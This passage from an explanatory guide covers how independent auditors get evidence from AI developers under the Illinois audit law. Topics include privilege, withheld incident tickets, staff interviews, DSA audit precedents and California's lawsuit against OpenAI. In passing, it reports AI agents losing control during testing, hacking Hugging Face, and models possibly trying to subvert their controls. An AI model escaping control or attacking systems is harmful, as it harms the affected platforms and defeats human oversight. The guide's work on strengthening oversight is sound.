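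OpenAI extended the visit and the team published detailed findings, so it would be unfair to call this a refusal. But the team could open more than its members could read, and a compliance auditor in that position should report both amounts. If software sorts the records, a person should read every record that supports a finding, plus a random sample of those the software set aside. Suppose it sets aside 5,000 and the auditor reads a random 100 of them without finding anything relevant. The auditor can then be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the records set aside are relevant, which could still be 150 records.

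### Legal privilege

A developer's lawyers can withhold some records regardless of what the protocols require. In American law, attorney–client privilege protects the lawyers' confidential advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, and an access log doesn't become privileged just because someone emailed a copy to the general counsel.

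Incident reviews are the hardest records to obtain. After a serious incident, a company often has its lawyers hire the investigators, so that their report goes to the lawyers and may be privileged. Companies have a decent reason to do this, since people who expect a lawsuit may otherwise write nothing down. But when the report is privileged, the auditor can't read what is probably the best account of what went wrong.

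Courts don't always protect reports prepared for a company's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report on its data breach, even though the security firm Mandiant had prepared the report for the bank's lawyers. The judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report without a lawsuit. By that reasoning, if a developer's framework promises a written review of every incident, a court might not treat the review as legal work even if a lawyer ordered it.

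A developer that would like to show the auditor a privileged document still has reason to hesitate, because sharing a lawyer's advice with an outsider generally waives the privilege, and people suing the company can then ask for it too. Work-product protection is harder to lose. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow Chemical had not lost it by showing material to its financial auditor, Deloitte, because Deloitte wasn't Dow's adversary. Whether a court would treat a safety auditor the same way is uncertain. The Illinois auditor's report goes in redacted form to the attorney general, who can take the developer to court, so the developer's lawyers may worry about what reaches that office.

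The worry is plausible. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 involving a loss of control. OpenAI's lawyers now have good reason to be careful about who reads records of those incidents.

Section 10 of the Illinois Act mentions neither privilege nor waiver. An auditor could argue that "all materials" includes privileged ones, but courts are usually reluctant to conclude that a legislature abolished the privilege with general words. The practical remedies avoid the argument:

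- The company gives the auditor a privilege log, which lists each withheld document's date, author, recipients and general subject, and the protection claimed.
- The auditor asks for the facts from another source, such as the original alerts and the engineers who handled them.
- For future incidents, the company writes two documents: a factual review under its framework, which the auditor can read, and separate legal advice, which the auditor can't.

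Writing two documents takes more work, and lawyers may object because the factual one could end up in court. But a developer will struggle to prove that it followed its framework's incident procedures if every account of an incident is secret.

### Trade secrets, personal data and other people's secrets

Trade secrets are the easiest of the remaining grounds to accommodate, because the auditor usually doesn't need the secret. To check that evaluators tested the final version of a model, the auditor needs the version's identifier and the dates, so the developer can redact the recipe for the training data. When the evidence can't be separated from the secret, the developer usually lets auditors read the records on its premises, provided they have signed confidentiality agreements and won't go to work for a competitor soon afterwards. OpenAI's announcement of its outside assessors, *Our first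 phase of embedded assessments*, has a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

The company can protect personal data by replacing each person's name with a code, which should stay the same throughout the records. If Larkfield blacks out every name instead, the auditor can't see that the engineer who asked for access to the weights also approved the request. With codes, the auditor can see that E-14 did both, and can ask for E-14's identity if it matters.

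Records may also contain third parties' confidential information. A customer's contract may forbid Larkfield from telling anyone about an attack on the customer's account, or a cloud provider may treat its own security reports as confidential. The company can start by asking for consent, which takes one email and often works. Many confidentiality clauses also make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. A developer could probably rely on that exception for an Illinois audit, but not for an audit under the voluntary White House accord. If the third party doesn't consent, the company can remove whatever would identify the customer and show the auditor what its own staff did.

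### The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

No developer has yet gone through an Illinois audit, so evidence of current practice has to come from a related activity. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would assess its models from the inside. In a description quoted by ITPro, OpenAI promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers.

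The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so their work is not a compliance audit. Three study how models behave and how well OpenAI would notice bad behaviour, and the fourth mainly helps OpenAI's researchers. But they need many of the same records as a compliance auditor, and the terms of their access are unusually public.

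Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms for all four agreements.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | A notable limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls; six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant data and code, monitoring systems | OpenAI chooses which employees it may talk to |
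| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
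| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's terms are the most worth copying. It can request more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will get the complete, unredacted findings. A compliance auditor could put all these terms into a contract, and none of them requires the company to reveal anything dangerous.

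The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would not apply to the Illinois audit, which also covers internal use and whose published report may omit only what the Act allows. OpenAI has attributed the Hugging Face incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally, so under such a ban the public might learn nothing about the next such model.

Two other terms would need changing for a compliance audit. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, which is sensible for screening out security risks and conflicts of interest but troubling if OpenAI could also reject the most sceptical people. A compliance audit contract can require a written reason for each rejection. Transluce also accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and desk space, whereas an Illinois auditor may take a fee.

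Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold data on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to check, because an outsider can't judge whether an unseen record is unfavourable. "Technical infeasibility" is broader than anything in the Illinois clause. If exporting a log would take an engineer three weeks, the company might call that infeasible, and the auditor should ask to search the log where it is.

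The scope of Apollo's work was already in dispute by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

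Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the signed agreement. But the access described publicly was to "selected" models and "relevant" training data, terms that two honest people could read very differently. Attaching a list of models, training runs and dates to the contract would have left much less to argue about.

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

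Anthropic has promised Accenture's evaluators employee-like access, but employees can have very different permissions. For example, a lawyer can't open the weight store, and an infrastructure engineer can't read the board's papers. METR's proposal from October, as Mother Jones quotes it, is more exact in saying that evaluators would ideally have the access "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". An audit contract could be more exact still by naming the job whose permissions the auditor gets. Because Accenture has many kinds of business, the two companies would have to check that they met the Act's rule on financial interests before Anthropic could hire it for the Illinois audit.

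A compliance auditor would only need to search the relevant Slack channels for messages about particular releases and incidents, as long as the auditor chooses the search terms. If the company chose them, it might search only for "incident" and miss a thread in which engineers called the incident "the weekend thing".

### The dismissals at OpenAI and the value of interviews

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face incident.

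Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Korbak writes that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers claimed in an open letter that Balesni had taken care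 to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI, however, said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described and that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. It added that it forgives good-faith mistakes, does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and would continue working closely with independent safety organisations. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

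Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI may have had a sound reason that it can't properly publish, or it may have punished people for being too helpful to METR. The accounts agree that the handling of information was at issue, which matters to an auditor. Whichever account is right, an OpenAI engineer who gets an invitation from an outside assessor now has reason to wonder what she could be fired for saying. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". That is her interpretation, but staff could become cautious without being sure she is right.

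The auditor should therefore be slow to draw conclusions from silence. Five engineers who report no problems may have decided not to mention any. The terms of Apollo's pilot add to the difficulty. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement would probably deter an employee with a complaint about her manager.

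Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule has some merit because an engineer can be mistaken or repeating gossip, and an auditor should look for independent support anyway. But a company's confirmation isn't independent support, and the Illinois auditor shouldn't need permission to report what a witness said.

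A few arrangements make interviews more useful:

- The auditor chooses the people from a full staff list, including some at random, so that being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as a complainer.
- The company tells staff in writing which subjects they may discuss, and promises not to punish anyone for an honest answer on those subjects.
- No manager or company lawyer attends, unless the employee asks for one.
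- The auditor has at least two contacts in each unit, in case one leaves.

The written permission lets an employee show that she stayed within its terms, and the company can still act against someone who hands over a secret that the audit didn't require. The Illinois whistleblower provisions protect only certain disclosures by certain employees, so the contract should extend the promise to everyone the auditor interviews.

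Interviews are most valuable for leading the auditor to records. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots". Suppose a Larkfield engineer mentions that people clear the weekend's alerts on Monday morning without really reading them. The auditor then searches the alert monitor and finds that on 31 of 52 Mondays somebody closed the whole weekend's alerts within two minutes. The finding rests on the log rather than on one person's impression, and the report needn't mention the engineer.

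### A request for 200 incident tickets

In its framework, Larkfield promises that staff will investigate every alert and notify the state on time. Citing this promise, the auditor asks Security for every ticket about a suspected safety incident from the past year and copies Infrastructure on the request.

The inventory lists 200 tickets. To check that count, the auditor gets the records of the paging system, which Infrastructure runs to wake engineers at night. The system sent 61 pages about safety alerts, and 57 of them match a ticket. The other four came from a drill that was already in the company calendar, so the auditor accepts the count.

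Security first releases 120 tickets and marks the other 80 "sensitive". Neither the Act nor the contract lists that as a ground for withholding a record, so the auditor asks for a specific reason for each ticket. Security reviews the 80 again and finds that the auditor can read 30 of them on the premises. The auditor records the result in a register.

| Tickets | How the auditor reads them | Recorded reason |
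| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | In the auditor's own office, with codes in place of names | No restriction beyond ordinary confidentiality |
| 30 | At Larkfield, with no copies; the company checks notes before they leave | Cybersecurity: the tickets describe weaknesses that Security has not finished fixing |
| 50 | Withheld; the auditor gets only the number, dates, severity and ground for each | Legal privilege for 32, open investigations of employees for 11, a customer's confidentiality clause for 7 |

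Reading the 120 tickets at 15 minutes each takes 30 hours. The 30 on the premises take 40 minutes each because the auditor has to write up each one before leaving the room, so they add 20 hours. The total is a little over six working days, which the auditor books with Security in advance.

The auditor then tries the remedy for each group of withheld tickets. The 32 privileged tickets concern one incident in May, which Larkfield's lawyers are reviewing. The auditor points out that engineers opened 20 of them before the lawyers became involved, so those 20 look like ordinary business records that the lawyers later collected. The general counsel expects a lawsuit and maintains the claim of privilege, and the disagreement is noted in the register. For the 11 tickets about employees, Larkfield agrees to review the restriction on a fixed date. It has asked the customer for consent to show the other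 seven and is waiting for an answer.

The severity column shows that Security gave its top rating to 12 of the 50 withheld tickets (24%) but only six of the 150 that the auditor can read (4%). The withheld tickets are therefore not a random quarter of the year's incidents, and the auditor can't assume that Security handled them as well as it handled the rest. This limits what the report can conclude about Larkfield's response to serious incidents.

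## What to do when a unit is left out or refuses

Larkfield's auditor can't read 50 of the incident tickets but has a list of them. An unlisted gap is more dangerous, because the auditor may write the conclusion without knowing about it.

### Signs that a scope has gone wrong

Work may move to an unaudited unit shortly before the audit. Suppose the scope that Larkfield signs in September lists Security, and in October the engineers who monitor internal AI agents transfer to a new unit called Applied Research. Companies often reorganise, so the transfer alone doesn't show that Larkfield is avoiding the audit. The auditor can compare organisation charts from the beginning and end of the period, then check who had permission to close alerts in each month. If the same engineers kept closing alerts after the transfer, the auditor should examine their work in the new unit too. A scope that covers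 "monitoring of internal agents, whichever unit does it" would include that work both before and after the transfer.

Staff may keep their records only in private channels, such as a chat group on personal phones whose messages disappear after a day. The auditor can't search a channel that nobody mentions, but decisions usually leave traces elsewhere. The auditor could pick ten changes that a system recorded, such as a filter switched off or an account restored, and ask for the discussion that preceded each. If seven have none, the auditor should ask where people discussed them. The auditor should also ask for an explanation if a team's official channel carried 400 messages a week before Larkfield announced the audit and 60 a week afterwards, while the number of alerts stayed the same. The auditor has no right to search personal phones, so Larkfield would have to tell staff to copy the relevant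 messages into its own system.

A company may publicly claim more than the audit's scope statement supports. For example, after an audit of its 2028 compliance with Section 10, Larkfield might announce that "independent auditors have confirmed our models are safe". The auditor checks such a claim against the scope statement, comparing the company, the models, the period and what the auditor judged. The contract can require the auditor's approval before the company describes the audit in public. The accounting firm BDO set a stricter condition in its audit of the social network X, forbidding anyone to reproduce or refer to *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) without written permission, except as X's legal duty to publish requires. A safety auditor needs a narrower condition, since outsiders should be free to quote and criticise a published report.

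A unit may also answer only through lawyers, which can be reasonable during a lawsuit. The auditor can ask a simple factual question, such as which system stored the alerts in May, and request that the engineer who ran it answer with a lawyer present. The auditor can also compare several of the lawyers' written answers with the logs. If the answers are accurate, the arrangement mainly slows the audit. But if the unit never lets its engineers speak, the auditor should treat this as a refusal of interviews.

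### The sequence after a refusal

Suppose Security refuses to release the log of weekend alerts. The auditor can respond in five steps:

1. Ask for a written reason within five working days. It should identify the record, the ground in the law or contract, and the person who decided. If no answer arrives, the auditor records a refusal.
2. Look for alternative evidence from a source that Security doesn't control, such as Infrastructure's paging records.
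3. If that isn't enough, take the dispute to the board committee, with a draft of the conclusion that the refusal would lead to.
4. If the committee doesn't resolve the dispute, change the conclusion and explain why.
5. Consider withdrawing if the missing evidence would make any report misleading, or if the auditor no longer trusts the people who supply the rest.

A manager may release a record once she has to sign a written reason for withholding it. The heads of some US departments have to give written reasons when they block an inspector general's audit. The draft conclusion is useful at the third step because it shows directors what the public would read, for instance "we could not determine whether anyone investigated weekend alerts". The auditor shouldn't offer to soften a different finding in return for the log. If the person who refused sits on the committee, the dispute should go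 to independent directors outside it.

The contract should also set a final date for handing over records, perhaps six weeks before the report is due. Otherwise a unit can agree to every request and still deliver its records too late for the auditor to review them.

### Qualified opinions and disclaimers under ISA 705

Financial auditors have a standard for the fourth and fifth steps, the IAASB's ISA 705. They choose an opinion based on whether they found a problem or lack evidence, and on how much of the financial statements could be affected.

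| | Effects material but limited | Effects material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor has the evidence and found a problem | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion is favourable "except for" something that the auditor describes. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts as a whole are wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. Effects are pervasive if they reach beyond particular items, could affect a substantial part of the accounts, or involve disclosures that readers need to understand the rest.

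Ten missing incident tickets at Larkfield would probably justify a qualified opinion. If Security and the Executive Office both refused the auditor, three of the ten framework topics would have no evidence, and a disclaimer on overall compliance would make more sense. A refusal by Security alone is harder to classify. It removes all the evidence on only one topic, the protection of unreleased weights, and some of the evidence on two others. But counting topics would understate the gap, because stolen weights could do far more harm than an outdated comparison with industry standards. The auditor could therefore reasonably treat the gap as pervasive.

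When managers impose a limit partway through an audit, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask them to lift it, inform the board and try other procedures. If the limit's possible effects are still pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise decline to give an opinion. If managers announce such a limit before hiring the auditor, ISA 210 requires the auditor to turn down the job unless the law obliges the auditor to accept it.

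In a safety audit, a published disclaimer is usually more useful than a withdrawal, because a withdrawal may leave the public without the findings the auditor did reach. Withdrawal makes more sense if the auditor suspects the company forged its records. The contract should let an auditor who withdraws explain the reason to the board and the state.

It is better for a safety audit to give a separate conclusion on each requirement, so that missing evidence affects only the conclusions that depend on it. If Security refuses to cooperate, readers may still need to know that the evaluators ran every required test. This departs from ISA 705, under which an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts can't normally give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report.

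### Missing evidence in European platform audits

Auditors already write separate conclusions under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Nineteen providers published the first round of reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The audits cover matters such as illegal content and advertising. As in the Illinois audit, a technology company hires the firm that checks whether it obeyed the law.

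The EU's access rights are more detailed than those in Illinois. Article 37 requires the company to cooperate with the auditor and not to interfere. According to the explanatory recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the company should send the necessary documents before testing starts, and the auditor can request more at any time. The auditor should also have access to databases, test environments, staff and premises. Where necessary, the company should help the auditor get data from its contractors. It shouldn't use the contract to influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. Since the Illinois clause mentions only "materials", an Illinois audit contract could borrow these more detailed terms.

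For each obligation, the auditor can reach a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion. Even with these rights, auditors sometimes reached none of the three.

| Audit | Obligations without a conclusion | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, 2023–24, by FTI Consulting | At least two: handling reports of illegal content properly, and keeping documents that support risk assessments | FTI could not get enough evidence |
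| X, 2024–25, by BDO | Ten | The Commission was investigating X's compliance with them |
| AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first round | Obligations under Articles 34 and 35, on assessing and reducing risks to society | The Commission was investigating these too |

FTI's report on X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), could mislead someone who reads only the list of audited obligations. FTI states that it left out obligations for which it had too little evidence. But the list includes the duty to handle reports of illegal content in a timely and objective way, and readers learn only from a later finding that FTI couldn't tell whether X did so. A safety audit should mark such gaps in the list itself.

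A missing document can also be evidence of a breach. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. FTI cited this among other failings in its negative conclusions on risk management. That treatment makes sense where the law requires the assessment itself. If Larkfield's framework requires a signed review before each release and nobody can produce one for the April release, the auditor should set a deadline for producing it and report a deviation if Larkfield misses that deadline.

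BDO's gaps had a different cause. It declined to reach conclusions on obligations under investigation because, it wrote, it lacked documents explaining the Commission's reasons for the investigation and the benchmarks behind it, which was beyond X's control. On this view, an auditor might approve something that the Commission, with better evidence, later condemns. Albert traces the practice to guidance from an industry group to which BDO belongs, and thinks that auditors also fear legal liability. But such conclusions were evidently possible, since FTI had reached them on some of the same obligations a year earlier, while the Commission was investigating. BDO could have tested X's own records and added that the Commission might know more. If safety auditors copied BDO's approach, they would reach fewer conclusions about an AI developer under investigation than about one that was not.

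BDO's overall opinion was "'Negative' (Qualified)", although it wrote that the result would have been "Positive with comments" without the ten obligations. Someone who saw only the word "negative" would think that BDO had found a breach, when it had reported missing evidence. BDO also writes that it expressed conclusions on 75 requirements. That total apparently includes the ten under investigation, on which it reached no conclusion, because it describes only 65 others: 51 with favourable conclusions and 14 for which it examined only the design of the controls.

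For the 14, BDO examined only the design of the controls because nobody had reported X needing to use them. One of the 14, Article 23(1), concerns suspending users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A count of zero over ten months on a platform of X's size is worth checking, as an AI developer's claim of no safety incidents would be.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management, citing the investigation and the unclear law, and then hired BDO for the next audit. Albert suspects that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. X may have had other reasons, and some European rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But BDO reached no conclusion on the risk obligations that FTI found X had breached, so the second audit didn't establish whether X had fixed the problems. A new safety auditor should start with the previous auditor's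 negative findings and missing evidence, and report what happened to each.

### What 50 withheld tickets cost

Suppose Larkfield's auditor reads 150 of the 200 tickets and finds no exception, meaning no alert that staff handled in breach of the framework. If all 50 withheld tickets are also fine, the exception rate is 0%. If all 50 are exceptions, it is 25%. When an auditor finds x exceptions among the tickets it reads, and the company withholds w of N tickets, the true rate lies between:

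**x ÷ N and (x + w) ÷ N**

The range is so wide because Larkfield chose which tickets to withhold. If the auditor had picked 150 of the 200 at random and found no exceptions, it could be 95% confident that there were no more than two among all 200, or 1%. The auditor reads 150 tickets either way, but the upper limit is 25 times as high when the company chooses them.

The overall rate can also hide a higher rate among the most serious incidents. Security gave its top severity rating to 18 tickets and withheld 12 of them, so the exception rate among those 18 could be as high as 67%.

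An independent reader, perhaps an outside lawyer or engineer, can narrow the range by reading the withheld tickets and answering the auditor's written questions, such as whether anyone investigated the alert. If the reader clears 40 of the 50, only ten are unknown, and the upper limit falls to 5%. The reader should start with the 12 most severe tickets, because if the remaining ten all came from that group, the rate among severe incidents could still be as high as 56%.

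The auditor has to check the reader's independence and competence, and can include five tickets that it has already read to see whether the reader gives the same answers. For privileged tickets, Larkfield's lawyers would first want to be sure that showing them to the reader didn't waive the privilege. If the lawyers allow the reader to see all but ten, the report could contain this paragraph:

> We examined whether Larkfield complied with Section 10 of the Illinois Act from 1 January to 31 December 2028. Larkfield's framework requires staff to investigate every safety alert and notify the state on time. We read 150 of the 200 incident tickets Larkfield listed for the year and found no exceptions. Larkfield withheld the other 50 from us. An independent reader examined 40 of these, including all 12 with the highest severity rating, and reported no exceptions. Larkfield claims legal privilege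 over the remaining ten, which nobody outside Larkfield and its lawyers has read. Larkfield could therefore have breached its framework in handling 0% to 5% of the tickets. Our conclusion on incident response does not cover those ten tickets.

The 5% limit holds only if the list of 200 is complete and the auditor and reader recognised every exception they saw. The paragraph also doesn't show whether the gap is material, because one ignored alert could matter more than nine late notices.

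### What Illinois requires in the report

The Illinois audit report must include findings on compliance and internal controls, any recommendations for improvement, and an account of the methodology and the information reviewed. It has no required section for evidence that the auditor couldn't get. The best place to record these gaps is the account of the methodology and information reviewed, with a reference in the conclusion so that readers don't miss them.

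The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the findings along with the redacted report, which is due within 30 days. Many people will read only the summary, and the Act doesn't say who writes it, so the audit contract should require it to list any missing evidence that limited a conclusion. The statement that Larkfield withheld ten tickets reveals no trade secret or security weakness, so the developer would struggle to justify redacting it from the report.

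The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can request access to the report, but the same redactions apply. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The legislators exempted unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public-records requests, so they did consider that the state might hold one, but the exemption doesn't give either office a right to demand it.

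### Whether refusing access is itself punishable in Illinois

The Act's main civil penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek them, by suing the developer, though the emergency management agency can itself impose $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. The clause on the main penalties lists failures including not publishing a required document, making a prohibited false statement, breaking the developer's own framework and not having a third party perform the audit "as required by subsection (d)", but it doesn't list refusing the auditor access.

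The attorney general could argue that the reference to subsection (d) covers a refusal. That subsection entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, so an audit done without them doesn't meet its requirements. On any other reading, a developer could hire an auditor, show it nothing and owe no penalty for failing to have an audit performed.

The developer could answer that it hired a qualified auditor, that the audit took place and that the report appeared on time. Courts often read penalty clauses narrowly, and the legislators could easily have added "or denies the auditor access" to the list. The access clause also does not specify who must grant access.

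The attorney general probably has the better argument when an entire unit's refusal keeps the auditor from judging a requirement. If Larkfield closes Security to the auditor, nobody independent has audited the protection of unreleased weights. The argument is much weaker when Larkfield withholds ten tickets out of 200, especially if it has a plausible claim of privilege. The audit duty doesn't begin until 2028, so no court has had to decide how much a developer may withhold.

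Other parts of the penalty clause may be easier to use. If Larkfield promises in its framework to give auditors access to every unit, a refusal violates the framework. If Larkfield keeps Security out of the audit and then announces that the audit confirmed its compliance with all of Section 10, the announcement may be a materially false statement. If the auditor withdraws and Larkfield doesn't hire a replacement in time, it has failed to have the audit performed.

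The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold would pay at most about 0.2% of that revenue for a first violation. Executives may worry more about a published disclaimer, particularly if customers or insurers read the reports.

### California's power to compel evidence from OpenAI

An auditor's access comes from a contract or from a statute that the auditor can't enforce alone. A state investigator can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. A subpoena can also cover more of a corporate group. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Hugging Face intrusion and defined "OpenAI" to include its foundation, parents, subsidiaries, affiliates, board members and employees. An audit contract could use a similar definition, but the contract would bind only the entities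 that signed it.

California opened a formal investigation of the same incident in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. On 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

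The California attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint through another news outlet. The attorney general's office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents.

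*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling the state and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Its spokesperson pointed to the detailed technical report and the independent report that OpenAI published, and said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

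If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, the power to compel evidence produced little evidence in the first weeks. METR's team, by contrast, was reading OpenAI's internal records in August with the company's permission. A voluntary review can start quickly because nobody has to argue about legal authority, but the company sets the terms.

The lawsuit may eventually give the state more information. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Unlike an auditor, a judge can order a company to hand over documents and punish it if it disobeys. But privilege still applies, and the parties may settle before much evidence becomes public.

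The money at stake may matter less than that evidence. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking profits.

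State subpoenas can't replace a yearly audit, because investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong and ask about that event, while an auditor also examines months in which nobody reported a problem. But when a developer refuses the auditor, a dated request, the written refusal and a precise list of the missing records would help the attorney general draft a subpoena. The audit contract should therefore let the auditor keep those documents and hand them over if the state lawfully demands them.
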